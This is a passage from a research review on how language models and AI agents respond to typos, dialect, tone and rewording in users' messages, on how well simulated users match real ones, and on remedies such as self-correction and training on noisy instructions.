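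Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of Chinese requests that had similar meanings but were written by different users, again using only three models. Requests with better content, vocabulary and mechanics still tended to get better replies. Organisation made almost no difference, and requests with better grammar tended to get slightly worse replies. A stricter test would compare different versions of the same request, which FABLE already contains.

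The effects varied by task. Replies to translation requests depended little on the user's grammar or mechanics, which fits Schmidtová and colleagues' finding that second-language phrasing in translation prompts did little harm. Fiction requests with richer vocabulary tended to get lower-rated stories.

FABLE tests only the first message of a conversation. The researchers argue that a worse first draft already puts the user at a disadvantage, because they have to spend time correcting it. That is reasonable, but the experiment can't show whether a few more messages would close the gap. A person who struggles to write the request may also struggle to explain what is wrong with the draft.

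*Native Design Bias* (2024) tested models on more than 12,000 prompts written by native and non-native English speakers. Models often gave less accurate answers to the non-native speakers. The gap was larger when native speakers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada were compared with everyone else, including native speakers from other countries. Telling a model whether the user was a native speaker also substantially affected its performance, so some of the harm may come from assumptions about the user rather than difficulty understanding the message.

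### Typos, spacing and tone in patients' messages

Medical advice is easier to compare than an essay because it leads to a decision. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, on about 200 health questions. Some came from Reddit posts, and others were generated cancer-patient messages, each with a medical record summary. The models answered in free text, and a smaller model then identified whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

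The researchers changed the messages in nine ways, two involving the patient's gender and the rest involving wording or format. Their typo program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, which turned "past few days" into "pastV feWw days". Another program inserted spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions. To change the tone, they had Llama 3 8B add hedges such as "maybe" or exclamations such as "wow".

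Each model answered every version three times. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the advice changed with the new wording than when the original message was repeated.

| Change to the message | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
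| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

All except the smallest of these effects were statistically significant. But the study didn't include the matched paraphrase that Yang and colleagues recommend as a second control, so a harmless rewording might have changed the advice about as often.

Typos mostly made the advice less consistent without clearly pushing it in one direction. They increased switches towards managing at home by only about 1 point, which could be chance. Colourful language increased these switches by 6.5 points, and increased those that were wrong, judged against clinicians' answers, by 5.9 points. Overall accuracy didn't change because other answers improved, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed the patients who were no longer advised to seek care they needed.

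A check with sampling randomness switched off is hard to interpret. According to the text, the researchers assumed no variation between clean runs, but the results table lists a 24% rate of changed advice for clean messages. With typos, the rate for decisions about managing at home was 24.8%. Typos therefore changed either about a quarter of these decisions or less than 1% of them, depending on which baseline is right.

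Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam and dermatology cases, presented both as written descriptions and as conversations between an AI doctor and a simulated patient. Typos lowered accuracy by 7.0 points with written descriptions and 6.5 points in conversations with several turns. The average loss over all seven changes in this part of the study was almost the same in both settings (7.5 and 7.6 points), so these results don't support the paper's statement that conversation amplifies the problem.

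These results are also weak evidence about the effect of patients' typing. The researchers apparently altered the case description given to the simulated patient, not the patient's messages. GPT-4 played the patient and may have corrected many of the errors before the doctor saw them. Putting the description in lower case also did about as much damage as typos, which is surprising because it leaves every word intact. Some other difference between the clean and altered runs may have contributed to the losses.

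### Positive and negative questions about a treatment

Newer models also reach different conclusions when a patient words a question differently. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the models questions such as "Does this treatment work?" and negative versions such as "Does this treatment not work?", providing the same summaries of clinical trials each time. Another model judged whether the two answers drew the same conclusion from the evidence.

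When a model answered the positively worded question twice, its conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time. When it answered one positively worded and one negatively worded question, they agreed 72.0% of the time. The wording therefore did not cause most of the disagreement, although the 4-point difference was statistically significant.

The gap was 3.0 points for single questions and 7.7 points in multi-turn conversations. In the multi-turn conversations, the user also mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, then pressed the model to agree that the treatment was safe or dangerous. The larger gap therefore reflects social pressure as well as wording.

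Plain language made no significant difference to agreement. In one pair of questions, the plain version replaced "uterine carcinosarcoma" with "womb cancer" and "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" with "treatment after surgery". The second replacement loses information, but the model could recover it from the trial summaries. Yun and colleagues point out that a system searching for its own evidence might find different documents for the plain version.

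### Comparing models with clinicians

If a patient adds "really" to a description of pain, a doctor might reasonably take the pain more seriously, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily making a mistake. Asking clinicians to judge both versions of the message helps to separate cases where the rewording changed the medical meaning from cases where only the model reacted to it.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 800 versions of patient cases, four models and 36 medical students. Three students judged each version, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The paper often calls the students clinicians, but they were still in training. They agreed with each other only modestly.

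The models advised patients to manage at home about 37 percentage points less often than the students did. The researchers also conclude that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the students. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the advice on the original case predicts the advice on the altered one. But this measure also depends on how varied the advice is. A model that recommends a test for every patient gives completely stable advice, yet it scores zero because there is no variation to predict. The models almost never advised managing at home and almost always recommended a test or referral, so their low scores could reflect uniform advice as much as unstable advice.

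The students changed their advice more than the models did when GPT-4 turned a case into a conversation or a summary of a conversation. With summaries, the students recommended that patients manage at home over 30% more often and recommended tests or referrals about 20% less often, while the models' overall advice hardly changed. The summaries may have left out important facts, so the students could have been right to change their advice.

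Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026) with ten qualified physicians, who had an average of 12 years' experience. The benchmark has 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases, and the physicians made 7,356 annotations on a subset of them. Five models answered the same three questions about managing at home, seeing a clinician and ordering tests. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians who had read the original case.

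The researchers changed gender and tone but did not add typos. They changed tone only in Reddit posts and cancer patients' messages, the sources written in a patient's voice. The first column of results below gives accuracy on all the original cases. The second gives the change in accuracy when the tone was colourful, compared with the original messages from the same two sources. The physicians' figure in that column is an estimate from the published results for each source. The last column averages all four changes of tone and gender, but covers only the cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same.

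| | Original cases | Colourful tone | Physicians' view unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | about −5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −10 | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7% | about −5 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.9% | −16 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 78.1% | more than −12 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.2% | about −4 | −1.3 |

Physicians respond to tone too, and Llama lost no more accuracy than they did on the colourful messages. The physicians' loss may be overstated, because their own votes determined the correct answers for the original cases, which raised their score there, while different physicians judged the rewritten versions. Some of the difference between their two scores is therefore ordinary disagreement between physicians.

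The last column is more useful for judging the models. It shows that they changed correct advice to incorrect advice in cases where the rewording did not change the physicians' majority view. Qwen and DeepSeek did this often, and GPT-4o and Llama less so. The column can't show that physicians are steadier than the models, because the researchers selected cases in which the physicians' view was stable. MedGemma's small loss is only weak evidence in its favor, since giving the most common answer every time would have scored about 84% to 86%.

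In one example, a cancer patient reports difficulty and pain when swallowing. The uncertain version says "some difficulty swallowing" and asks whether this is "likely" a side effect. The physicians recommended a visit and a test or referral for both versions, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations for the uncertain one. In another example, hedging led all five models to start recommending a test for a patient with stomach pain, although the physicians still considered it unnecessary.

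The direction of the effect also differs between studies. *The Medium is the Message* found that altered messages tended to reduce the care that models recommended, while Gourabathina and colleagues found that models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that rewording often made this worse. The studies used different models, and the 2025 paper warns that its results don't establish a consistent direction. The models in all three of the group's studies are well behind today's best models.

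A model can agree with clinicians and still give bad advice. If physicians take anxious patients less seriously, a model with the same bias will agree with them. Two messages may also differ medically even when most physicians give the same yes-or-no answer to both, because a physician's level of concern can change without changing the answer.

### Restaurants and products

Recommendations that depend on taste have no expert answers to check against, so Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, measured whether a user's language variety changed what a model recommended. They gave six open-weight models a list of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for the best 20. They wrote the questions in Southern American English, Indian English or a mixture of Hindi and English, without stating what food the user wanted,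 and repeated each question with 20 different lists.

Llama 3.1 70B recommended an average of 5.9 more Indian restaurants when the question mixed Hindi and English than when it was in Southern American English, and 3.8 more when it was in Indian English. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the differences were 2.5 and 2.1 restaurants, respectively. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended about 3 more Indian restaurants for Indian English than for Southern American English, but fewer for the Hindi-English questions than for Indian English. One test statistic reported for the Mistral models is too small for the significance level given with it, so their results warrant more caution.

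The larger gpt-oss model showed no significant difference between varieties. However, the researchers discarded every response that didn't contain exactly 20 names, and judging by their published statistics, they appear to have discarded far more responses from gpt-oss than from Llama. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weaker evidence of fair treatment than it seems.

They also asked for 20 products from lists covering seven categories of Walmart goods. Llama 3.1 70B recommended more sports, home, clothing and exercise products, and fewer beauty and personal care products, for the Hindi-English questions than for the other varieties. Someone who mixes Hindi and English has no obvious reason to want more exercise equipment, so these shifts are harder to explain as guesses about the user's culture than the restaurant results are.

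A user who writes in Indian English may be pleased to see more Indian restaurants, or may be tired of software that assumes a preference, and the test can't distinguish these cases. Some models' recommendations did differ between the sets of questions, but dialect may not have been the only reason, because the wordings weren't closely matched. One Southern question asked for "down-home restaurants", which suggests traditional American cooking, while its Indian English counterpart asked for "proper good restaurants". Each variety had only ten questions about restaurants and ten about products, and the new lists changed the restaurants but not the questions, so a phrase like "down-home" affected a tenth of the Southern American English restaurant results. There was also no Standard American English version, so the study can't show whether the Indian English and Hindi-English questions raised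 the number of Indian restaurants or the Southern ones lowered it.

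## Whether synthetic errors match those real users make

Synthetic errors can match real ones in how often they occur, what kinds they are, and how much they change an assistant's results. A match in one of these doesn't guarantee a match in the others. For example, a program and a person might both misspell 6% of words, but if the person mostly leaves out apostrophes and the program scrambles product names, the assistant will probably do much worse on the program's messages.

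Native speakers' ratings of generated dialect and code-switching are evidence about the kinds of features people use, but not about how often people write that way or how much it affects an assistant's accuracy.

### How often people make errors

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) introduced realsim, a framework for comparing simulated users with real ones. They chose 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the user spent at least four turns on one task, such as planning a trip or applying for a job. A model summarised each task in fewer than 20 words. Seven simulated users then attempted the same tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. The researchers used LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, to count likely errors in the real and simulated messages.

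Six of the simulated users were general models, prompted with a reminder that people make typos, punctuate imperfectly and tend to be lazy, and an instruction not to overdo it. Each played either "a human user" or a persona that suited the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes. The seventh, UserLM, is a small model trained on the user messages in WildChat.

| User | Error rate | Words per conversation | Errors per 100 words, if the rate is per conversation |
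|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 9.17 | 150 | 6.1 |
| UserLM | 10.77 | 90 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 9.91 | 659 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, task persona | 6.52 | 2,102 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic persona | 2.06 | 418 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, task persona | 2.95 | 524 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 2.00 | 309 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3, task persona | 1.98 | 412 | 0.5 |

By the error rates Liu and colleagues report, GPT-5.2 makes about as many errors as real users do, while GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 make far too few. They don't state the unit, but the rate is probably the average number of errors per conversation. They also report the distance between the simulated and real distributions of error counts. For GPT-4o mini, the two distances (7.11 and 6.22) exactly equal the differences between its error rates and the real users' rate, which suggests that the rate is an average count.

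If so, the last column is a fairer comparison. GPT-5.2 with the generic persona made as many errors as a person only because it wrote more than four times as much. Every prompted model made errors at a quarter of the human rate or less, and UserLM made them at about twice the human rate. If the published figures are instead errors per 100 words, GPT-5.2 comes close to the human rate. Evaluators who want to match that rate would need to know which reading is right.

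A simulated user can also come close to real users' average error count without matching how their errors are spread across conversations. With the generic persona, GPT-5.2's average differs from the real users' average by only 0.74, but its distance from the real distribution is 4.02, meaning its error count would have to change by about four per conversation to match. UserLM's average is further off, by 1.60, but its distance is only 1.87. Part of this advantage may come from UserLM's training on WildChat, which is also the source of some test conversations.

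Even if the error counts matched perfectly, the errors themselves could differ. A rule-based checker may flag an unusual name or a dialect form, and it can easily miss a typo that produces another real word. UserLM's vocabulary was also much less varied than real users', with a lexical diversity score of 21 against 59, while the prompted models all scored above 110.

Liu and colleagues also compared error counts across 16 subject areas. Gemma 3 made too few errors in every area, but it tended to make more in the areas where people did, with a correlation of about 0.7. The correlation for UserLM was 0.58. With only 16 areas, the difference between the two could be chance, but a simulator with a realistic overall error count is evidently not always better at varying its errors by subject.

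The gap was even wider in reports of campus incidents. *VicSim* (Li, Liu and Huang, 2025) used chat logs from 2018 and 2019 in which people at colleges reported problems such as noise and theft to safety dispatchers. Models received a summary of the incident and the conversation so far, then wrote the person's next message. A classifier checked both the real and generated messages for 36 types of grammatical error. It found no errors in about 4% of the real messages, compared with more than 88% of the messages from models that had not been trained against a detector.

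Most of the human errors were in punctuation, usually a missing full stop at the end. Many people would not consider this a mistake in a chat message, and the real messages averaged fewer than ten words. The classifier was trained on a general grammar-correction dataset, and its 94% accuracy was measured on sentences from its own validation data, not on chat messages, so it may have applied the standards of formal prose to quick messages. The 96% of messages with an error also can't be compared with realsim's rate, because this figure counts each message once, however many errors it contains.

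Li and colleagues then trained their simulator against a detector, a second model used to distinguish simulated messages from real ones. This lowered the share of simulated messages without errors, though it stayed above 55%. The simulator mainly learned to leave out final punctuation and rarely reproduced less common errors, such as misspellings. The detector relied heavily on punctuation. It was right 88% of the time when the human message had a punctuation error, but only 25% of the time when it had no errors.

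The simulator's error rate therefore moved closer to the human rate mostly because of one kind of error. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between the simulator's mix of errors and the human mix, and 0.88 for GPT-4. They describe their simulator as the stronger match, but GPT-4's correlation is higher.

### Which errors people make

People often misspell words by writing what they hear. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 German errors by hand and found that 34% came from the sound of the word and 32% were missing letters. One sound-based error was "zieht" (pulls) for "sieht" (sees). The letters *s* and *z* are far apart on a German keyboard, so a program that creates typos by picking neighbouring keys would not make this substitution. The misspelling is also a real word, so a spelling checker could miss it.

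The remaining third included letter swaps, such as "Eltren" for "Eltern" (parents), wrong verb forms, extra letters and other errors. Belinkov and Bisk's programs only rearranged letters or replaced them with neighbouring ones, so they didn't reproduce the two most common kinds of error. A translation model trained on keyboard typos handled such typos well, but did no better on human errors than a model trained on clean text.

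The sample is so small that the gap between 34% and 32% is about one error, so the exact percentages mean little. The sample also reflects who wrote the text, and none of the writers were addressing a chatbot. The German errors came from Wikipedia revisions and from people learning German, who may spell unfamiliar words by ear more often than fluent speakers do. The French errors came from Wikipedia edits, and most involved accents, words that sound alike or verb endings. The Czech errors came from essays by non-native speakers and included wrong capital letters, consonants and word endings.

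In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) collected human typing errors paired with clean versions. Three people retyped 1,190 English questions. They could see the original question but not the text they were typing, so they couldn't notice and correct their typos. About 52% of the retyped questions differed from the original by at least one character, and 26% by at least two.

This method captures typing slips but not misspellings by people who don't know how a word is spelled, because the typist can see words like "Rhineland" on the screen. The errors also lack the effects of autocorrect and of rereading a message before sending it. Chatbot users can make both kinds of error and may correct some of them, so neither the retyped questions nor the German sample is a good estimate of the mix of errors in user messages.

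The two teams also disagree about what counts as natural noise. Belinkov and Bisk collected misspellings that people had made, inserted them into other sentences, and called the result natural noise. Their program replaced every word that had a recorded error, about 40% of the words in the German test set. Ravichander and colleagues consider such errors synthetic, because nobody made them in the sentences where they were inserted.

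They disagree partly about which test of realism matters. The inserted misspellings are real human errors, but the program set how often and where they appeared. Position can make a large difference. When Ravichander and colleagues put synthetic typos in every noun and adjective in the questions, the score of BERT, an older language model, fell by 11.7 points. Typos in every conjunction, pronoun and article lowered it by 6.7 points.

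### What the errors cost

*NoiseQA* tested human and generated typos on the same questions, so their effects can be compared. The generator replaced letters with neighbouring ones and corrupted about 25% of the words, while people retyping the questions corrupted about 9%. The table gives F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer. Its fourth column estimates how much generated typos would lower F1 if they affected only 9% of the words, assuming the loss is proportional to the number of corrupted words.

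| Model | Clean score | Loss, generated typos | Same loss scaled to 9% of words | Loss, human typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 14.2 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.4 | 11.6 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The generated typos lowered the models' performance four to seven times as much as the human ones. Most of this difference comes from the generated typos being more frequent, as Ravichander and colleagues suggest. But after scaling for frequency, the losses are still higher than those from human typos for all four models, so the kind or position of the errors probably matters too. One person typed "WHat has a Lama determied to do?", where the extra capital is unlikely to hide the meaning. The generator's version of the same question was "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?", which misspells the name the question is about.

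Human misspellings can do more harm than synthetic ones. In Zhao and colleagues' test, misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history lowered models' performance more than MulTypo's simulated keyboard errors did, although a program chose how many Wikipedia misspellings to insert and where.

*NoiseQA* found that synthetic errors overestimated the harm from typing but underestimated the harm from speech. The speech recogniser had a word error rate of 17% on synthetic voices and 31% on human ones. BERT lost 7.6 points with the synthetic voices and 17.5 with the human ones.

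Synthetic noise was more useful for comparing models. The four models ranked in the same order on generated and human typos, with RoBERTa ahead of BERT, although BERT had scored slightly higher on clean questions. This is encouraging for anyone who only needs to choose between models, but the comparison covered only four, and most of their scores were far apart to begin with. All four are also much older than today's chat assistants.

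### Simulated and human users on the same tasks

Live conversations with people have no clean version for comparison, but evaluators can still check whether an agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with people. *Lost in Simulation* does this with the expected calibration error, which groups tasks by difficulty and averages the gaps between the two success rates:

Calibration error = sum over difficulty levels of (share of human attempts at that level × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|)

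The researchers ran τ-bench's shop tasks five times each, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successful runs from zero to five. Each human participant played the customer in four tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

With participants in the United States, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer. It completed only 39.0% of the tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. If each level of simulated success had a sixth of the attempts, these gaps of 30.8 and 21 points would account for 5.1 and 3.5 points of the total calibration error of 15.1 points.

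The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 20.3 for speakers of African American English (AAE). Simulated users predicted AAE speakers' results less accurately, but this largely reflects the gap in success rates (50.6% for SAE speakers and 39.4% for AAE speakers). The simulated success rate averages 50% by design, because its six levels are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%. That average is close to the SAE speakers' and 10.6 points above the AAE speakers'. With equal numbers of attempts at each level, the calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between the simulated and real averages, so about half of the AAE speakers' 20.3 points follows from their lower success rate.

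The way the researchers chose the tasks also inflates the calibration error for everyone. A task that failed in all five simulated runs may have failed partly by chance, and some further runs would probably succeed, so even a second set of runs with the same simulated customer would have a calibration error above zero. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to a different difficulty level. The instruction may have caused some of these moves, but with only five runs per task, chance could also explain many of them.

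The choice of simulated user also affects the results. On all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This 9-point difference is larger than the loss from typos in many of the single-message tests.

### Whether dialect caused the gap

The lower success rate for AAE speakers is good evidence that the agent served them worse, but much weaker evidence that their dialect was the reason. The researchers asked White and Black participants in the United States which variety of English they used every day. They kept White participants who answered mostly SAE and Black participants who answered mostly AAE, and left out people who used a mixture or weren't sure. The comparison therefore can't separate dialect from race, or from other differences between the groups that the researchers didn't control for.

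The researchers also didn't count dialect features in the messages. Someone who speaks AAE at home may type something close to SAE to a shop's assistant. The published statistics don't show whether this happened, but the two groups wrote similarly in the ways the researchers measured. SAE speakers averaged 12.6 words per message and AAE speakers 12.4. Both groups used polite words such as "please" in about 19% to 20% of their messages.

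Misunderstood wording could still have contributed. Lin and colleagues found that the same model, GPT-4o, was less accurate when AAE speakers reworded benchmark questions. The errors in the shop tasks also fit this explanation. The agent took the right action with wrong arguments in 39.0% of tasks with AAE speakers and 25.2% with SAE speakers, while the groups differed much less in other kinds of error.

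But the customer can also cause a wrong argument, for example if a participant picks a different item or payment method from the one in the instructions. The researchers reviewed 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of them to the user and 24% to the agent. In 45 failed conversations with simulated users, they attributed 40% to the user and 49% to the agent. They didn't report these figures by dialect, so it isn't clear how much of the gap came from the way participants carried out the tasks.

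The gap also grew with age. It was 8 points among participants aged 18 to 34 and 19 points among those aged 55 and over, though the oldest group had only 22 AAE speakers, so its result is less certain. If dialect alone caused this pattern, older participants would presumably have used stronger dialect. The researchers could have checked this by counting dialect features in the messages.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving the agent each AAE speaker's message both as written and rewritten in SAE, with the same details and conversation history. AAE speakers would need to check that the rewriting preserved the meaning. If the agent made more correct tool calls after the rewriting than after a harmless paraphrase, the original wording would be at least partly responsible for the agent's errors.

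### Communication style and task success

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on all 165 original τ-bench tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The simulators did worst on communication style, one of several measures combined in the paper's User-Sim Index. They scored between 22 and 61 out of 100 on it, while separate groups of people scored 87 when compared with each other.

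The score for each feature of style is twice the smaller of GPT-4o's value and people's, divided by the sum of the two, times 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, for a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, against 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7. The communication score is the average of the scores for eight such features, including message length, dashes and repeated phrases.

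None of the eight covers spelling, grammar or dialect. The low scores are strong evidence that simulated customers write longer and more polite messages than people do, but they don't show whether the simulators make too few typos. The human messages may be slightly tidier than usual, because the researchers used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants played their role badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

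The agent appeared more successful with most general-purpose simulators than with people. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. But a simulated user can evidently write quite unlike a person and still produce roughly the right success rates. The researchers measured calibration error using five difficulty levels, based on the average success rate across all the simulators, which makes the measure less sensitive to a few lucky or unlucky runs. The error between separate groups of people was 8.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B came within a point of that, although their communication scores were only 26 to 39.

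In realsim, UserLM's distribution of error counts was the closest to that of real users, but realistic errors are of little use if the simulated user can't carry out the customer's task. On τ-bench, UserLM had a communication score of 31 and a calibration error of 14.0 points, and it sometimes began a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

If separate groups of people can differ by about 8 points, the 11.7 points for SAE speakers in *Lost in Simulation* may not be much worse than the disagreement expected between people. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different agents, tasks and difficulty levels.

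Asking GPT-5 mini to behave more like a human didn't reliably help. On 50 tasks, the researchers told it to vary its tone, reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share of messages with dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. The researchers tested only one prompt on one model, and another prompt might work better. Still, evaluators who add a typo persona should compare the agent's success rate with human results as well as checking the typos.

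## Correcting noisy input and training on it

Developers can make an assistant more tolerant of imperfect messages by correcting each message before the assistant acts on it, or by training the assistant on such messages. Correction works with any model, but it adds a step to every turn and can introduce new errors. Training adds no such step once the model is in use, but it requires access to the model's weights and may change how the model handles ordinary messages.

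### Rewriting the message first

In self-denoising, the model rewrites noisy text and then does the task with the corrected version. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compared this with several other remedies on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. The models classified texts, for example film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers altered only the instruction and searched for the most damaging edits, so the noise was closer to an attack than to ordinary typing. The table shows what share of its accuracy with the unaltered instruction a model lost, averaged over both models and three tasks.

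| Remedy | How it works | Character errors | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Smoothing | Swaps influential words for more predictable ones | 11.0% | 18.2% |
| Ensembling | Takes the majority answer over several rewritten instructions | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Representation alignment | Trains the model to process noisy and clean instructions alike | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Self-denoising, once | The model rewrites the instruction | 1.6% | 13.0% |
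| Self-denoising, repeated | Rewrites until nothing changes, at most five times | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Repeated, with training | The same, after training on 2,900 noisy and clean pairs | 3.0% | 7.2% |

A single rewrite removed about four-fifths of the loss from character errors but only a quarter of the loss from replaced words. A misspelling such as "clahsify" has one likely original, but when "Evaluate the sentiment" becomes "Estimating the emotion", every word is spelled correctly and there is little sign that anything needs correcting. Repeating the rewrite barely helped.

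Agrawal and colleagues rate the trained corrector best because it removed 59% of the loss on average, while the untrained model removed 44% by rewriting repeatedly. But the untrained model did better on typos alone. The trained corrector may also have had an advantage, since some of its training pairs came from PromptBench, which supplied the test instructions. None of the methods noticeably changed accuracy when the instruction was already clean.

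Yu and colleagues, who tested French text with typos and missing accents, combined text restoration with calibration. Restoration, which corrects the text before it reaches the model, recovered some of the lost accuracy. Calibration adjusts the model's scores for the answer options, for example to offset a general bias toward one of them. Trying both makes sense because most of the answers that typos made wrong in that study were close calls, which a small adjustment could reverse. But this kind of calibration needs a fixed list of options, so it can't directly help an agent that has to fill in a delivery address.

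### Corrections that damage names and codes

A corrector that treats every unusual string as a typo could rewrite a customer's message to a shop about a water filter.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| As typed | Please cancle the TEH-40 filter and send teh recipt to Ms Thier. |
| After correction | Please cancel the THE-40 filter and send the receipt to Ms Their. |
| Corrected with values protected | Please cancel the TEH-40 filter and send the receipt to Ms Thier. |

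A capable agent would probably have understood the message as typed. After the correction, it searches for a product that doesn't exist and a customer with the wrong surname. Correcting the message again won't help, because it no longer appears to contain errors.

Agrawal and colleagues couldn't have found this problem in their experiment, because an instruction to classify film reviews contains no surnames or product codes. Their results are therefore better evidence for correcting a developer's fixed instructions than for correcting customers' messages.

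Masking can protect values here too, as it does when a program adds typos. It is easy for codes with a regular pattern but harder for surnames, especially if the customer types the surname Thier as "thier", without a capital or a title. Another option is to give the agent both the original and corrected messages, so that it can work out the request from the corrected one and copy names and codes from the original. If the customer has mistyped the surname, the original is wrong too, and the agent has to search for similar names or ask. Tests of a corrector should count the correct values it changes, because average accuracy can rise despite these errors.

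### Correcting a dialect

Some systems translate African American English (AAE) into Standard American English (SAE) before a language model reads it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) criticises this approach because it erases the dialect without removing the model's bias against it. The paper also cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses AAE.

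The objection is strongest when the user sees the result. Someone who asks an assistant to finish a post or tidy up a letter may get back text that no longer sounds like them. A hidden translation that only helps an agent find a customer's order does less of this harm, and if the agent handles SAE much better, the customer might prefer the translation to a failed request.

But a hidden translation can still change the meaning. In African American English, "my router be dropping the connection" means that the connection drops regularly. A corrector that turns it into "my router is dropping the connection" makes it sound like a fault happening right now. The customer doesn't see the translation and so can't correct it, and a support agent might check the line, find that it works and close the case.

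### Tuning on altered instructions

Instruction tuning trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested whether damaging some of the instructions makes a model more robust. They altered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions in about 123,000 examples from three public datasets, then tuned two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on each version.

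The alterations were misspellings, missing function words such as "the", and shuffled, deleted, replaced or inserted words. Several of these go well beyond rewording. For example, deleting "sentence" and "order" from "Which sentence has the correct adjective order" forces a reader to guess the task from the answer options.

The table gives accuracy when every instruction in the test was altered. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

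| Model | MMLU, clean tuning | MMLU, fully altered tuning | BBH, no tuning | BBH, clean tuning | BBH, fully altered tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.9% | 69.2% | 54.9% | 50.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 61.2% | 55.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80.5% | 80.6% | 68.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4% | 72.8% | 68.1% | 70.1% | 70.8% |

Most of the gains over clean tuning are under one point. The largest are on BBH, where Qwen 2.5 7B gained 3.2 points when all the training instructions were altered and 4.2 points when half were. But the same model scored just as well with no tuning, so altering the instructions mainly avoided the drop in score that clean tuning caused.

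Performance losses on clean input were also small. Llama 3.1 70B had one of the larger losses, falling from 82.3% to 80.2% on GSM8K maths problems when half of its training instructions were altered. With all of them altered, it scored 82.0%.

The study's other GSM8K results look faulty. Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned on clean instructions, scored 80.6% when no test instructions were altered, 12.6% when a quarter were and 44.6% when all were. Altering more instructions shouldn't make a test so much easier. The scores on partly altered tests rise roughly in proportion to the share of altered instructions, as they would if the scoring program had given no credit for questions with unaltered instructions.

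Alajrami and colleagues also tuned Llama 3.1 8B on instructions with all their words shuffled, and it did about as well on clean benchmarks as a model tuned on the originals. They suggest that models can often infer the task from the material that accompanies an instruction. This helps when a benchmark question is obviously a maths problem, but much less when a customer's message is the only statement of what they want. In that case, a model that has learned to pay less attention to exact wording could do worse.

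### Contrastive training

CoIPO, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, introduced, trains a model to respond to a noisy prompt as it would to the clean one. Each training example has a noisy prompt, its clean version, a clean prompt for an unrelated task and the correct answer to the original task. The method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of the answer after each prompt:

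Loss = KL(noisy ‖ clean) − KL(noisy ‖ unrelated)

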